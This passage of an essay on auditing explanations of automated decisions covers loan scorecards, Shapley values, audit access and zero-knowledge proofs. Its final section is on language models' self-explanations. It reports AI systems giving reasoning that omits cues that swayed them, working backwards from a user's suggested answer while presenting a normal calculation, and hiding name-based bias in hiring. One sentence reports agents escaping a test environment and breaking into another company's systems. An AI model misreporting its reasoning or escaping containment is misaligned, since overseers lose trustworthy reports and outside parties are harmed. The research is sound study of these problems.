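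Passing this test proves little about whether an explanation matches the model. Replacing the scorecard's weights of 60, 30 and 50 with random numbers would change the Shapley values, as it should. But faulty software that swapped the two shares, giving 55 to debt and 85 to history, would also pass, because its output depends on the weights too.

### Models with planted reasons

Researchers have no list of true reasons to check explanations against, so they build models whose workings they know and test whether explanation software identifies those workings.

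In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour. In one, the weight on a number depends on a yes/no field, much as a lender might count salary differently for older and younger applicants. In another, some inputs have no effect on the answer, so an explanation should give them no credit. The collection includes generators for seven kinds of tabular data, two kinds of image data and one kind of text data. It also exposed a discrepancy, which users would have struggled to notice on real data, in a popular library's implementation of an explanation method.

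Building the networks by hand avoids a common weakness of tests that plant a rule in data and train a model on it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that generated the data from those the model uses. The model may learn something other than the planted rule, and an accurate explanation will then look wrong. The *AGOP-IxG* benchmark, for instance, measures how much credit explanations give to pure-noise features. Its own method gave noise the least credit on every synthetic dataset, but a trained model can pick up some noise by accident, and a faithful explanation would have to report it.

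Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead derive the true answer from the trained model, defining a component's true importance as the change in output when they remove it. They created images, tables and time series from which they could remove a component without leaving an unrealistic input, then tested nine widely used methods and reported significant limitations. On the loan scorecard, their definition would make the true answers 110 and 80, and it would mark the exact Shapley values wrong by 25 points each.

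Anyone can read the scorecard's whole formula, yet it gives no ground for calling 110 the true share and 85 a false one, since each is the answer to a different question. Lee and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with general logical formulas. Even though the user specifies the formula, they list the correct attributions as unavailable and measure infidelity instead. Planted models therefore solve only part of the missing-answer problem, because the mechanism is known but someone still has to decide how to divide a joint effect.

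One way to test explanation software is to run it on a planted model, which is built so that the right explanation is known. If the planted model only adds up points, there is one right answer for each baseline about how much each feature contributed to the score, and software that gives a different answer has a fault. A pass is better evidence about a bank's model when the planted model resembles it, with a similar number of features and similar overlaps between them.

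### Stability

Two applicants with nearly identical records should normally get the same reasons. Yeh and colleagues measure the largest change in the explanation within a small distance r of the case:

Max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and a lower score is considered better. A bank could get a perfect score by telling every applicant that the reason was their debt ratio, whatever the model relied on. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend reducing sensitivity only as far as possible without making the explanation less faithful to the model. In most of their experiments, averaging the explanation over nearby inputs reduced sensitivity and improved faithfulness.

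An unstable explanation can also be right. If the scorecard's debt flag switches on at a ratio of 40%, applicants at 39.9% and 40.1% get different scores and should get different explanations. A change in the explanation is worrying when there is no matching change in the output. Lee and colleagues give the example of a function that stays at zero for inputs up to 100 and then rises steadily. Its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at 100, although the output hardly changes. Testers should therefore record how much both the output and the explanation change.

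Some of the variation between runs of a post-hoc method comes from sampling, and an exact calculation removes it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that instability is built into these methods and that nobody can correct it. Runs can also agree with each other and still be inaccurate. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared SHAP's feature rankings with exact Shapley values on models with six to ten yes/no features. SHAP got the whole order right in only 113 of 3,200 cases, and in about 70% it put more than four pairs of features the wrong way round, though some of those pairs may have been near ties. With ten features there are only 1,024 sets of features to evaluate, so an auditor can often do the exact calculation and avoid these errors.

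Retraining raises a harder problem because no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features overlap heavily, as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows with a computer-checked proof. In the earlier example of two equally accurate scorecards, debt is the larger factor in one and short history is the larger factor in the other. If the bank switches between them, a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. The bank could avoid this by giving up completeness and leaving the two features unranked, for example by reporting them as joint reasons.

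### Whether people can use the explanation

An explanation can match the model and still mislead its reader. To test for this, a tester can show people an applicant's record and the explanation, ask them what the model would output if one value in the record changed, and run the model on the changed record to check their answers. Comparing their accuracy with that of a second group that sees only the record shows how much the explanation helped.

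Suppose the bank had set its cut-off at 650. People who read that debt lowered the applicant's score by 85 points would probably add 85 to 560, get 645, and predict that she would still be refused after paying off her debts. The model would give her 670 and approve her. At the real cut-off of 600, the same reasoning correctly predicts approval, but only by luck. A test with several cut-offs would reveal the misunderstanding.

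Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't test whether it matches the model. Yeh and colleagues noted in 2019 that most evaluations were subjective, including surveys of user satisfaction. A borrower who expects debt to matter may well find a letter about debt convincing even if the model didn't use it. The results also depend on who takes part, because a loan officer who reads attributions every day may understand one that confuses an applicant.

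### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what even a perfect reader can infer from some attributions. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share it would get alone.

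They consider someone who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near the case, for example whether a slightly lower debt ratio would raise the score. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is:

Specificity ≤ 1 − Sensitivity

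Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee anything better.

Suppose a model scores applicants only on their debt ratio, giving 560 points at 45% and 660 at the baseline of 30%. A complete method must attribute the whole difference, −100 points, to debt. It gives the same −100 whether the score rises, falls or stays flat between 44% and 46%, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a small repayment would help.

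The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the case and that part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks can. Linear models cannot do this, and attributions describe them correctly. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP is wrong half the time on the models that banks use.

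Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and varied features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing when used to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets. These results count heavily against advice such as "reduce your debt a little and your score will rise", but not against the statement that debt accounts for 85 points of the gap from a faultless applicant.

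Researchers have drawn different lessons from the theorem. *VARSHAP* (2025) accepts that SHAP depends on how the model behaves far from the case being explained, and proposes a method based on how the model behaves near that case. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that the theorem supports methods designed for a specific task, and defends imperfect explanations as a source of scientific hypotheses. That defence depends on researchers testing the hypotheses afterwards, so it offers little to an applicant whose dispute ends once the explanation is given.

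Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model many times on inputs close to the case. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models that were sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate. Anyone who can run the model can do this, and then needs the attribution less.

### Credit for irrelevant features

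Huang and Marques-Silva found a different fault, which affects even exact Shapley values. In a lending version of one of their logical examples, a lender approves working people with a high income and retired people with high savings. It refuses a working woman with a low income and high savings. If all eight combinations of the three features are equally common, the Shapley values are −3/8 for her income, −1/4 for working and +1/8 for her savings, even though the lender never considers a working person's savings.

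They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that guarantees the decision and would no longer do so if any feature were dropped. The only such set here is that she works and has a low income, so her savings are irrelevant. Her savings still get credit because the Shapley calculation includes orders in which savings are added before whether she works. At that stage, high savings do raise the average chance of approval. The +1/8 correctly measures an average effect but is misleading about what counted in her case.

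Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 possible rules with four yes/no features. In 61.7% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case. This happened in about 10% of all cases, and in 3% to 59% of cases for models fitted to six public datasets. They assumed that features were yes/no and that every combination was equally common. These assumptions don't hold for real applicants, so the rates can't be applied to a bank's model. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) answers part of this objection with examples in which the features and outputs vary continuously.

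Another possible reply is to use a single baseline, which *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) left to future work, but whether this helps depends on the baseline. Comparing the woman with a working applicant who has a high income and high savings solves the problem in this case, because she differs only in income and so income gets all the blame. Comparing her with a retired applicant who has a low income and low savings makes the problem worse, because her savings get +1/2 and working gets −1/2.

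*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the quantity that SHAP averages, not to the Shapley value itself. Its proposed replacement gives a set of features a value of 1 if fixing them guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise. Income and working then get 1/2 each, and savings get 0. On the original loan scorecard, debt and short history also get 1/2 each, because the refusal needed both. With a cut-off of 650, debt gets 1, because high debt alone would guarantee refusal.

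On 11 datasets, Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with software that computes these corrected scores. They rated the match between the two methods' top five features from 0 to 1, giving most of the weight to the top three. The average match ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset on iris flowers. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris result. For complex models, their software checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases. A low match is evidence of error in SHAP only if one accepts their definition of relevance. The case for that definition is good when an applicant wants to know what decided her refusal, but weaker when a developer wants to know what moves scores in general.

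## What an auditor needs in order to check an explanation

A bank that refuses a loan also writes the letter explaining why. It usually chooses the model, the explanation method, the baseline and the letter's wording, and it knows that the applicant may use the letter to challenge the decision. Several research groups have shown that an organisation in this position can make its explanations misleading. To check whether the letter is accurate, an auditor therefore needs evidence that the bank can't tailor to the dispute.

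### The case against post-hoc explanations in disputes

Bordt and colleagues, whose work on baselines and counterfactuals came up earlier, made a broader argument that post-hoc explanations fail when the parties' interests conflict. It has four premises:

1. The organisation that gives the explanation and the person who receives it want different things.
2. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision.
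3. The organisation can therefore choose among many plausible explanations, and an outsider has no objective ground for rejecting its choice.
4. Nobody can check an explanation without querying the model, and anyone who can query the model would do better to test it directly.

They conclude that these explanations are "either trivial or harmful" in a dispute. If the law requires strong explanations, they think organisations should use interpretable models, although they knew of no research on how well those models work when there is a conflict of interest.

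The conflict is plain when a bank refuses a loan, but developers who are debugging their own model want an accurate explanation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends post-hoc explanations in medicine, where developers and doctors mostly share a goal, though it also reports research in which explanations made people more likely to over-rely on the machine. A hospital and its software supplier may cooperate until a patient sues, so a chart that developers made while debugging, before anyone complained, is better evidence than one a party commissioned for the lawsuit. A bank has more to lose from misleading a regulator, which comes back, than from misleading an applicant it may deal with only once.

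There is no single true reason for a decision when features have a joint effect. Nothing in the loan scorecard determines how to divide the 50-point penalty for having both high debt and a short history. But this doesn't make every explanation a matter of choice. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat explanations as statistics, which summarise a model much as an average summarises a dataset. They accept that a counterfactual answers a clear question, as does an anchor, a rule stating that everyone within certain limits gets the same decision. They say that many attributions don't, because methods that are all meant to measure a feature's importance give very different answers.

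A counterfactual is thus true or false of the bank's model, whatever the bank's motives for sending it. Counterfactuals and exact Shapley values both come from running the model itself, so Leonelli goes too far in arguing that post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output and therefore cannot support a challenge. Bordt and colleagues make a weaker claim.

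The premise I find most persuasive is that the bank is free to choose. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random labels. The first was 96% accurate and the second learned nothing useful, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, so someone who reads only the explanations may not be able to tell whether the model works. A regulator could fix the method, settings and baseline in advance, but the bank would still choose the model. An outsider would struggle to show that it should have picked a different, equally accurate one.

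An explanation can still be useful when an auditor can query the model. *XAudit* (2022) found in its experiments that explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, but it left incorrect explanations, the main worry in a dispute, to future work. A stronger reason for examining the explanation is that the auditor's job is sometimes to check the bank's letter. If the law requires the bank to state its main reasons accurately, testing the model for discrimination won't show whether it did so. Bordt and colleagues are right that an auditor looking for discrimination should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model, but their argument doesn't apply when the auditor has to establish whether an explanation is accurate.

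### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor only run inputs and see outputs, from white-box access to a model's internal workings. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and internal test results. Members of the public often have less access than any of these, because they see only the decisions and explanations that the organisation gives them.

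| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations only | Whether they contradict each other | Whether explanations that cover few people are accurate |
| Queries to the model | Whether a stated change reverses the decision; how groups compare | How the model treats untested inputs; whether the answers come from the model in use |
| Model internals | Which inputs the calculation uses, if the model is simple enough to read | Why the organisation built it that way |
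| Training data and records | Where a fault came from; which alternatives the organisation considered | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

Suppose a consumer group collects refusal and approval letters from 1,000 applicants to the bank. One letter says that the bank refuses everyone with both high debt and a short history. In the earlier population, 80% had high debt and, independently, 10% had a short history, so about 80 of the 1,000 should have both. One approval among them would disprove the claim. The group could not test a statement that debt lowered someone's score by 85 points, because the letters don't include other people's scores.

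The rule is easy to test because it covers 8% of applicants. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proved that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population that each explanation covers. If an explanation applies to one applicant in 100,000, the group would need about 100,000 letters to expect one relevant case.

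Explanations of models with many features can cover far fewer people than that. In an artificial example, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed that a straight-line explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Explanations may cover more people in real loan data, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check simple rules on tables with few features. Their results don't apply to SHAP, which doesn't specify a group of similar cases that an explanation covers. The consumer group still can't check a SHAP explanation, because it makes no prediction about other applicants that their letters could contradict.

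*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least the ability to query the model. With query access, an auditor can run the reset tests described earlier and, given the baseline, recalculate the applicant's Shapley values. Comparing selection rates between groups, as New York City's bias audits of hiring tools do, also requires only the model's outputs.

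In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what further access adds. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and estimated the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups. More queries generally reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the internals reduced it by 1 to 3. The classifiers had five inputs, so these figures won't transfer to a bank's model, but the pattern probably will, because an auditor can measure a gap in average outputs from the outputs alone.

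An auditor learns much less from queries about inputs that nobody has tried. A scorecard with three yes/no fields has eight possible combinations of answers, and an auditor can test them all. With 20 such fields there are more than a million, and with amounts such as income there is effectively no limit. Casper and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a model never fails in a particular way.

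A developer could also give false answers to an auditor's queries. Query results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice only if the auditor is querying the system in use, though *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the match as guaranteed. In a second experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's output for a different input. A detector using only the yes/no predictions did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score and the model's internal layers raised its result to about 0.69 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector was still weak, and auditors would do better to run a copy of the model themselves.

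The applicant could also have some access to the model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* finds that a single counterfactual chosen by the bank is an inefficient way to find errors in data, and proposes letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. If she suspects the bank recorded her debt ratio wrongly, she could enter the correct figure. She couldn't learn how the bank treats other people from a few queries about herself.

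An auditor with access to a model's internals can establish that something is absent. The loan formula contains no term for postcode, which proves that the postcode field cannot affect any applicant's score, including those nobody has tested. Such proof is rarely possible for large neural networks. Casper and colleagues suggest looking for traces of a fact inside the network. If no classifier can recover a user's politics from a language model's internal activity, that is better evidence than any number of sample conversations that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. These tools also need to be validated. When Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to spot language models' lies, the detectors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds.

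An auditor can use training data and records to learn about people's choices that can't be seen in the model itself. These might show that the bank tried three baselines and kept the one that put credit history first, or that staff chose a field because it tracked ethnicity. But Bordt and colleagues warn that checking the work of a large development team takes staff and money that an examiner may not have.

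Companies resist deeper access because they fear losing trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor can run tests on the company's servers without copying the model, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to refuse access altogether, though it does justify controlling it. Courts can also order disclosure.

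Companies have often given outsiders little access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, outside assessors of the most advanced AI systems mostly had the same access as the public, apart from limited pilots of deeper access. Later that year, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

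### Records that make an explanation repeatable

A dispute may begin months after the refusal, when the bank has updated its model and its customers have changed. To check the original letter, the auditor has to repeat the calculation behind it, which requires:

- the version of the model that made the decision, with any code that prepared its inputs
- the applicant's exact inputs at the time
- the baseline data
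- the version of the explanation software
- the method and all its settings
- the random seed, a number that fixes which samples the software draws

If the bank loses the version of the model it used, an auditor may not be able to identify that version from the bank's old decisions. The two scorecards described earlier approve and refuse exactly the same people but give different main reasons. A letter that cites debt is accurate for only one of them, and the auditor can't tell from the decisions alone which one the bank was using.

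Losing the baseline causes a similar problem. Suppose the letter gave short history as the main reason, using a baseline of customers of whom 80% had high debt. By the time of the dispute, only 10% of customers have high debt, and the bank didn't keep the old data. Recalculating with current customers gives about −79 for debt and −52 for history, so debt is now the main reason. The auditor can't tell whether the letter was wrong or the result differs because the customers changed.

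The auditor also needs the original inputs, the software version and the settings. If the bank has overwritten the applicant's debt ratio with a newer figure, the auditor will be explaining a different application. A later release of the software may have corrected a fault or changed a default, so it may give a different explanation. Without the settings, the auditor can't tell whether the software used independent or conditional filling-in, and so whether the postcode should get any share.

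The seed matters when the software works from a sample. If it sampled only one of the two orders in the first loan example, the seed would determine whether the main reason was history or debt. Real software samples many orders, so its results vary less, but chance can still decide between two reasons that are nearly tied. An auditor without the seed can repeat the calculation many times and see how often each reason comes first. This shows whether the letter is plausible, but not whether the bank got that result.

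Even with complete records, the bank could have tried many seeds and kept the one it liked, or altered the records before handing them over.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic commitment lets an auditor detect altered records. It is a short string of characters computed from a file, such as the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the file, and the bank can't later produce a different file that matches it. If the bank publishes the string in January and a dispute starts in June, an auditor who receives the model can recompute the string and confirm that nobody has changed the file since January. The bank could commit to its baseline data and settings in the same way.

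The applicant doesn't have the model, so she can't do this check. A zero-knowledge proof lets her check a calculation without seeing the secret data behind it. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen who could prove that she qualifies for an income-based benefit without revealing her income.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied these tools to LIME as a response to Bordt and colleagues. Their system works as follows:

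1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights and fixes the settings for LIME. It also commits to a secret random number.
2. The applicant submits her data with a random number of her own. The software combines the two numbers into the seed, so neither side can choose the samples.
3. The bank sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.
4. Her software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

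The proof covers the samples, the model's output for each one and the simple formula that LIME fits to them. Repeating the fitting process inside the proof would be slow, so the system only proves that the formula is very close to the best possible fit.

For small neural networks, a proof took 1.17 minutes to produce and 0.11 seconds to check, and was 10.4 kilobytes long. At that rate, a server like the one used in the tests, with 64 processors, could produce proofs for 1,000 refusals in under 20 hours. A variant that explains the nearest point where the decision changes took 4.85 minutes to prove and 0.30 seconds to check. However, the networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the other models tested were forests of five or six decision trees. Converting the networks' numbers to a form the proof software can use also reduced accuracy by about 1%.

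Proofs take much longer for larger models because they have to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that needs 803 seconds to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters processed one text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). In Yadav and colleagues' tests, LIME used 300 altered copies of each applicant's data. At 803 seconds per copy, the proofs would take almost three days per applicant. Proofs are getting faster, and the same paper lists a system that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which would cut the time to a little over three hours. Proving time is therefore a serious obstacle for large language models, but much less of one for a small credit model.

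There are less demanding ways to check that a calculation was done properly. Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware, which is fast but requires trusting the chip maker. Several companies could also run the same calculation and investigate any difference, which works if at least one is honest and they remove the small variations between machines. For a single lawsuit, it may be simpler to give an independent expert the committed model under a confidentiality agreement.

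A valid proof shows that the committed model and settings produce this explanation for these inputs. The proof will still pass if the bank entered the wrong debt ratio, if LIME's settings are poorly chosen, or if the dispute is about something LIME doesn't measure. Yadav and colleagues say that a trustworthy explanation must also be faithful, stable and resistant to manipulation, and that their system doesn't guarantee these properties.

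The proof also doesn't help if the bank built the committed model to mislead. *ZKBoost* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a proof that an XGBoost model, a common tree-based type, was trained on a committed dataset using the stated procedure. That would reveal a departure from the procedure, but not errors in the dataset. It also wouldn't stop the bank from honestly training two equally accurate models and committing to the one whose refusal letters it preferred. Every proof would pass, and the auditor would need the bank's development records to discover that the bank had chosen between two models.

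## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

Suppose an employer gives a language model a job description and an applicant's résumé, and the model replies that it would reject her for "insufficient experience". The model wrote that reason the same way it wrote the decision, one word after another. The reason is therefore more output from the model, rather than a measurement of the model made with explanation software. It can be fluent and sensible whatever the decision depended on. The same is true of the reasons an insurer gets when it screens claims with a language model.

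### Where the stated reason comes from

A reason that a model writes after its decision can't have influenced that decision. When a model has rejected a résumé and is asked why, it continues a text that already contains the résumé and the word "reject", and it writes something that plausibly follows. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When asked how, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. An analysis of its internals showed that it had relied partly on memorised patterns for adding numbers of about that size.

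Many models also write out their reasoning before they decide, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text can influence the decision, because the model calculates each new word from all the words before it. But those words also include the résumé, so the decision can depend on something that the written steps leave out. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct figure of 13 a few lines later without noting the correction or showing how it got 13.

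Researchers can analyze a model's internals without relying on what the model writes about itself. They record the numbers inside the model as it calculates, change some of them and see what happens to the output. This requires white-box access.

### Counting how often the reasoning mentions a cue

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers usually plant a cue and see whether the model's reasoning mentions it:

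1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers option C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer switched to the one in the cue.
4. They count how many of those cases mention the cue in the reasoning.

Mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue ÷ all switched answers

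Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they rearranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. The models' written explanations gave reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

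In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers added cues to questions that pointed to a particular answer. In cases where the cue changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on twelve models with publicly available weights and found that they mentioned the cue at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more responses as mentions. Within the study, two ways of judging the same 10,276 switched answers gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The rate also varied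 by cue, and was 35.5% when the cue was a claim that the model had chosen the answer before and 79.4% when it was a claim that someone had got into the answer key. An expert therefore can't assume that a model's published rate holds when the cue is a name on a résumé.

The applicant will probably see only the final answer, which is a worse record than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found mentions of the misleading cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keeping the reasoning helps an auditor, but Young also found that neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the cue in 11.8% of the cases in which a model followed it.

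The newest results for final answers are no better. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (*Did the Model Use That?*, 2026) asked eleven leading models general-knowledge questions, included a user's suggested answer, and told each model to finish by naming any supplied information its answer depended on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer, but gave it at most once in four reruns without the suggestion. Nine of the eleven models named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. The rate was 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1-sol.

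GPT-5.5 did better, at 55%, but it also named the suggestion in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. A mention therefore doesn't prove that the model used the cue. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) similarly warns that attempts to make models mention cues more often may lead them to mention things that played no part in their answers.

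Training can help if it targets the statement that the user reads. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model to mention influential suggestions in its reasoning, its final statements were still no better than guessing. They then trained four smaller models on final statements they had corrected using the reruns. These models' average of accuracy on influential information and accuracy on non-influential information was 85% to 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. One of them still made an error in about one in six responses across several kinds of information, so its statement would need checking in any individual dispute.

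Visible reasoning has become a less complete record in recent models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening.

### What a missing mention proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests treat an incomplete account as a false one, when no short text can list everything that affected a large calculation. In their cue tests on small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that left out the cue. But in many settings, replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so some of that text did contribute to the answer. When they sampled the reasoning sixteen times with a professor's opinion as the cue, one model had nearly a 90% chance of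 mentioning the cue at least once. Repeated sampling barely raised the chance of a mention when the cue was hidden in the formatting or in data tags.

This is a good defence of written reasoning as a research tool, but it is less useful to the rejected applicant, who gets one explanation rather than sixteen. If she alleges that her name counted against her, an explanation that omits the name fails on the disputed point, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

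Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* how a model's reasoning can leave out a cue that affected its answer without any single sentence being a lie. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of such a cue, and pasted it into a prompt without the cue. The more of the reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model reached the cued answer. The cue had affected many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider.

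They then had a small model, Qwen3-8B, assess résumés under different names. On average, differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women's and white men's names. This is a statistical estimate from eight prompts, chosen because the model's answers to them varied, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. The result does show that a reason such as "insufficient experience" could be a real step towards a rejection and still appear more often under some names than others.

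Larger models have the same problem. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias in simple hiring tests that told the models not to discriminate. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of fourteen models, found only one that favoured white-sounding names. An auditor shouldn't assume which group a model will favour, and should test it with the employer's actual instructions.

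### Analysing the model's internals

The attribution graph is the best-known way to trace a language model's internal steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) produced these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a replacement model to imitate the original using 30 million components, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they mapped how the active components affected each other and the next word. They then grouped related components by hand, labelled the groups and tested the map by suppressing groups in the original model.

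For example, the model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that it first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas components with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is strong evidence that it used this intermediate step.

The method also exposed a misleading chain of thought. The researchers gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said the user had got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, but the graph indicated that it had worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps led to those instead.

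Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure measures how often they found a graph useful, not how often a graph was right, and the examples they published are successes. In the cosine case, they already had a good idea of what they would find, which an auditor may not. The method also doesn't trace why a model attends to one part of a prompt rather than another. In the hiring dispute, it might show that the name affected the decision without showing why the model attended to it.

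A narrower analysis may be more useful. Karvonen and Marks had a model assess résumés without names, and still found a racial gap between applicants linked to historically Black colleges and those linked to mostly white ones. Colleges also differ in prestige, so swapping them doesn't isolate race. The researchers therefore used a separate dataset to find the pattern of activity inside the model that distinguished Black from white candidates, and neutralised it while the model assessed the résumés. The gap shrank to below 2.5%. This is better evidence than the college swap alone that the model had inferred race, although the pattern may have carried other information too.

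To offer an attribution graph as evidence, an expert would have to make it from the same model version, instructions and résumé as the disputed decision. The graph describes only a replacement model, so the expert should write down what they expect from the graph to happen when parts of the original model are suppressed, and then test that prediction. The other side should also receive the graphs that didn't work and an estimate of how much of the original model's calculation the replacement failed to reproduce. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling of the graph's parts, which leaves less to one analyst's judgement, but automatic labels can be wrong too. The expert would also need an error rate for the method, perhaps from testing it on models with planted reasons.

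### Rerunning the application under another name

An auditor who can run the employer's model can test the rejection directly. The auditor resubmits the résumé with the same instructions and settings, changing only the name, and this time the model recommends an interview.

If the model always gives the same output for the same input, this rerun proves that the rejection depended on the name. With the same experience and a different name, the applicant would have got an interview. The stated reason couldn't prove or disprove this, because the model could have written "insufficient experience" whether or not the name affected the decision. The reason may still be partly true. If adding three years of experience under her own name also gets her an interview, the model applied an experience requirement, but a stricter one than it applied to the other name.

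*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* made its models' decisions repeatable by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. If the employer used a higher temperature, the auditor should use it too, since a test at zero would examine a procedure the employer didn't follow.

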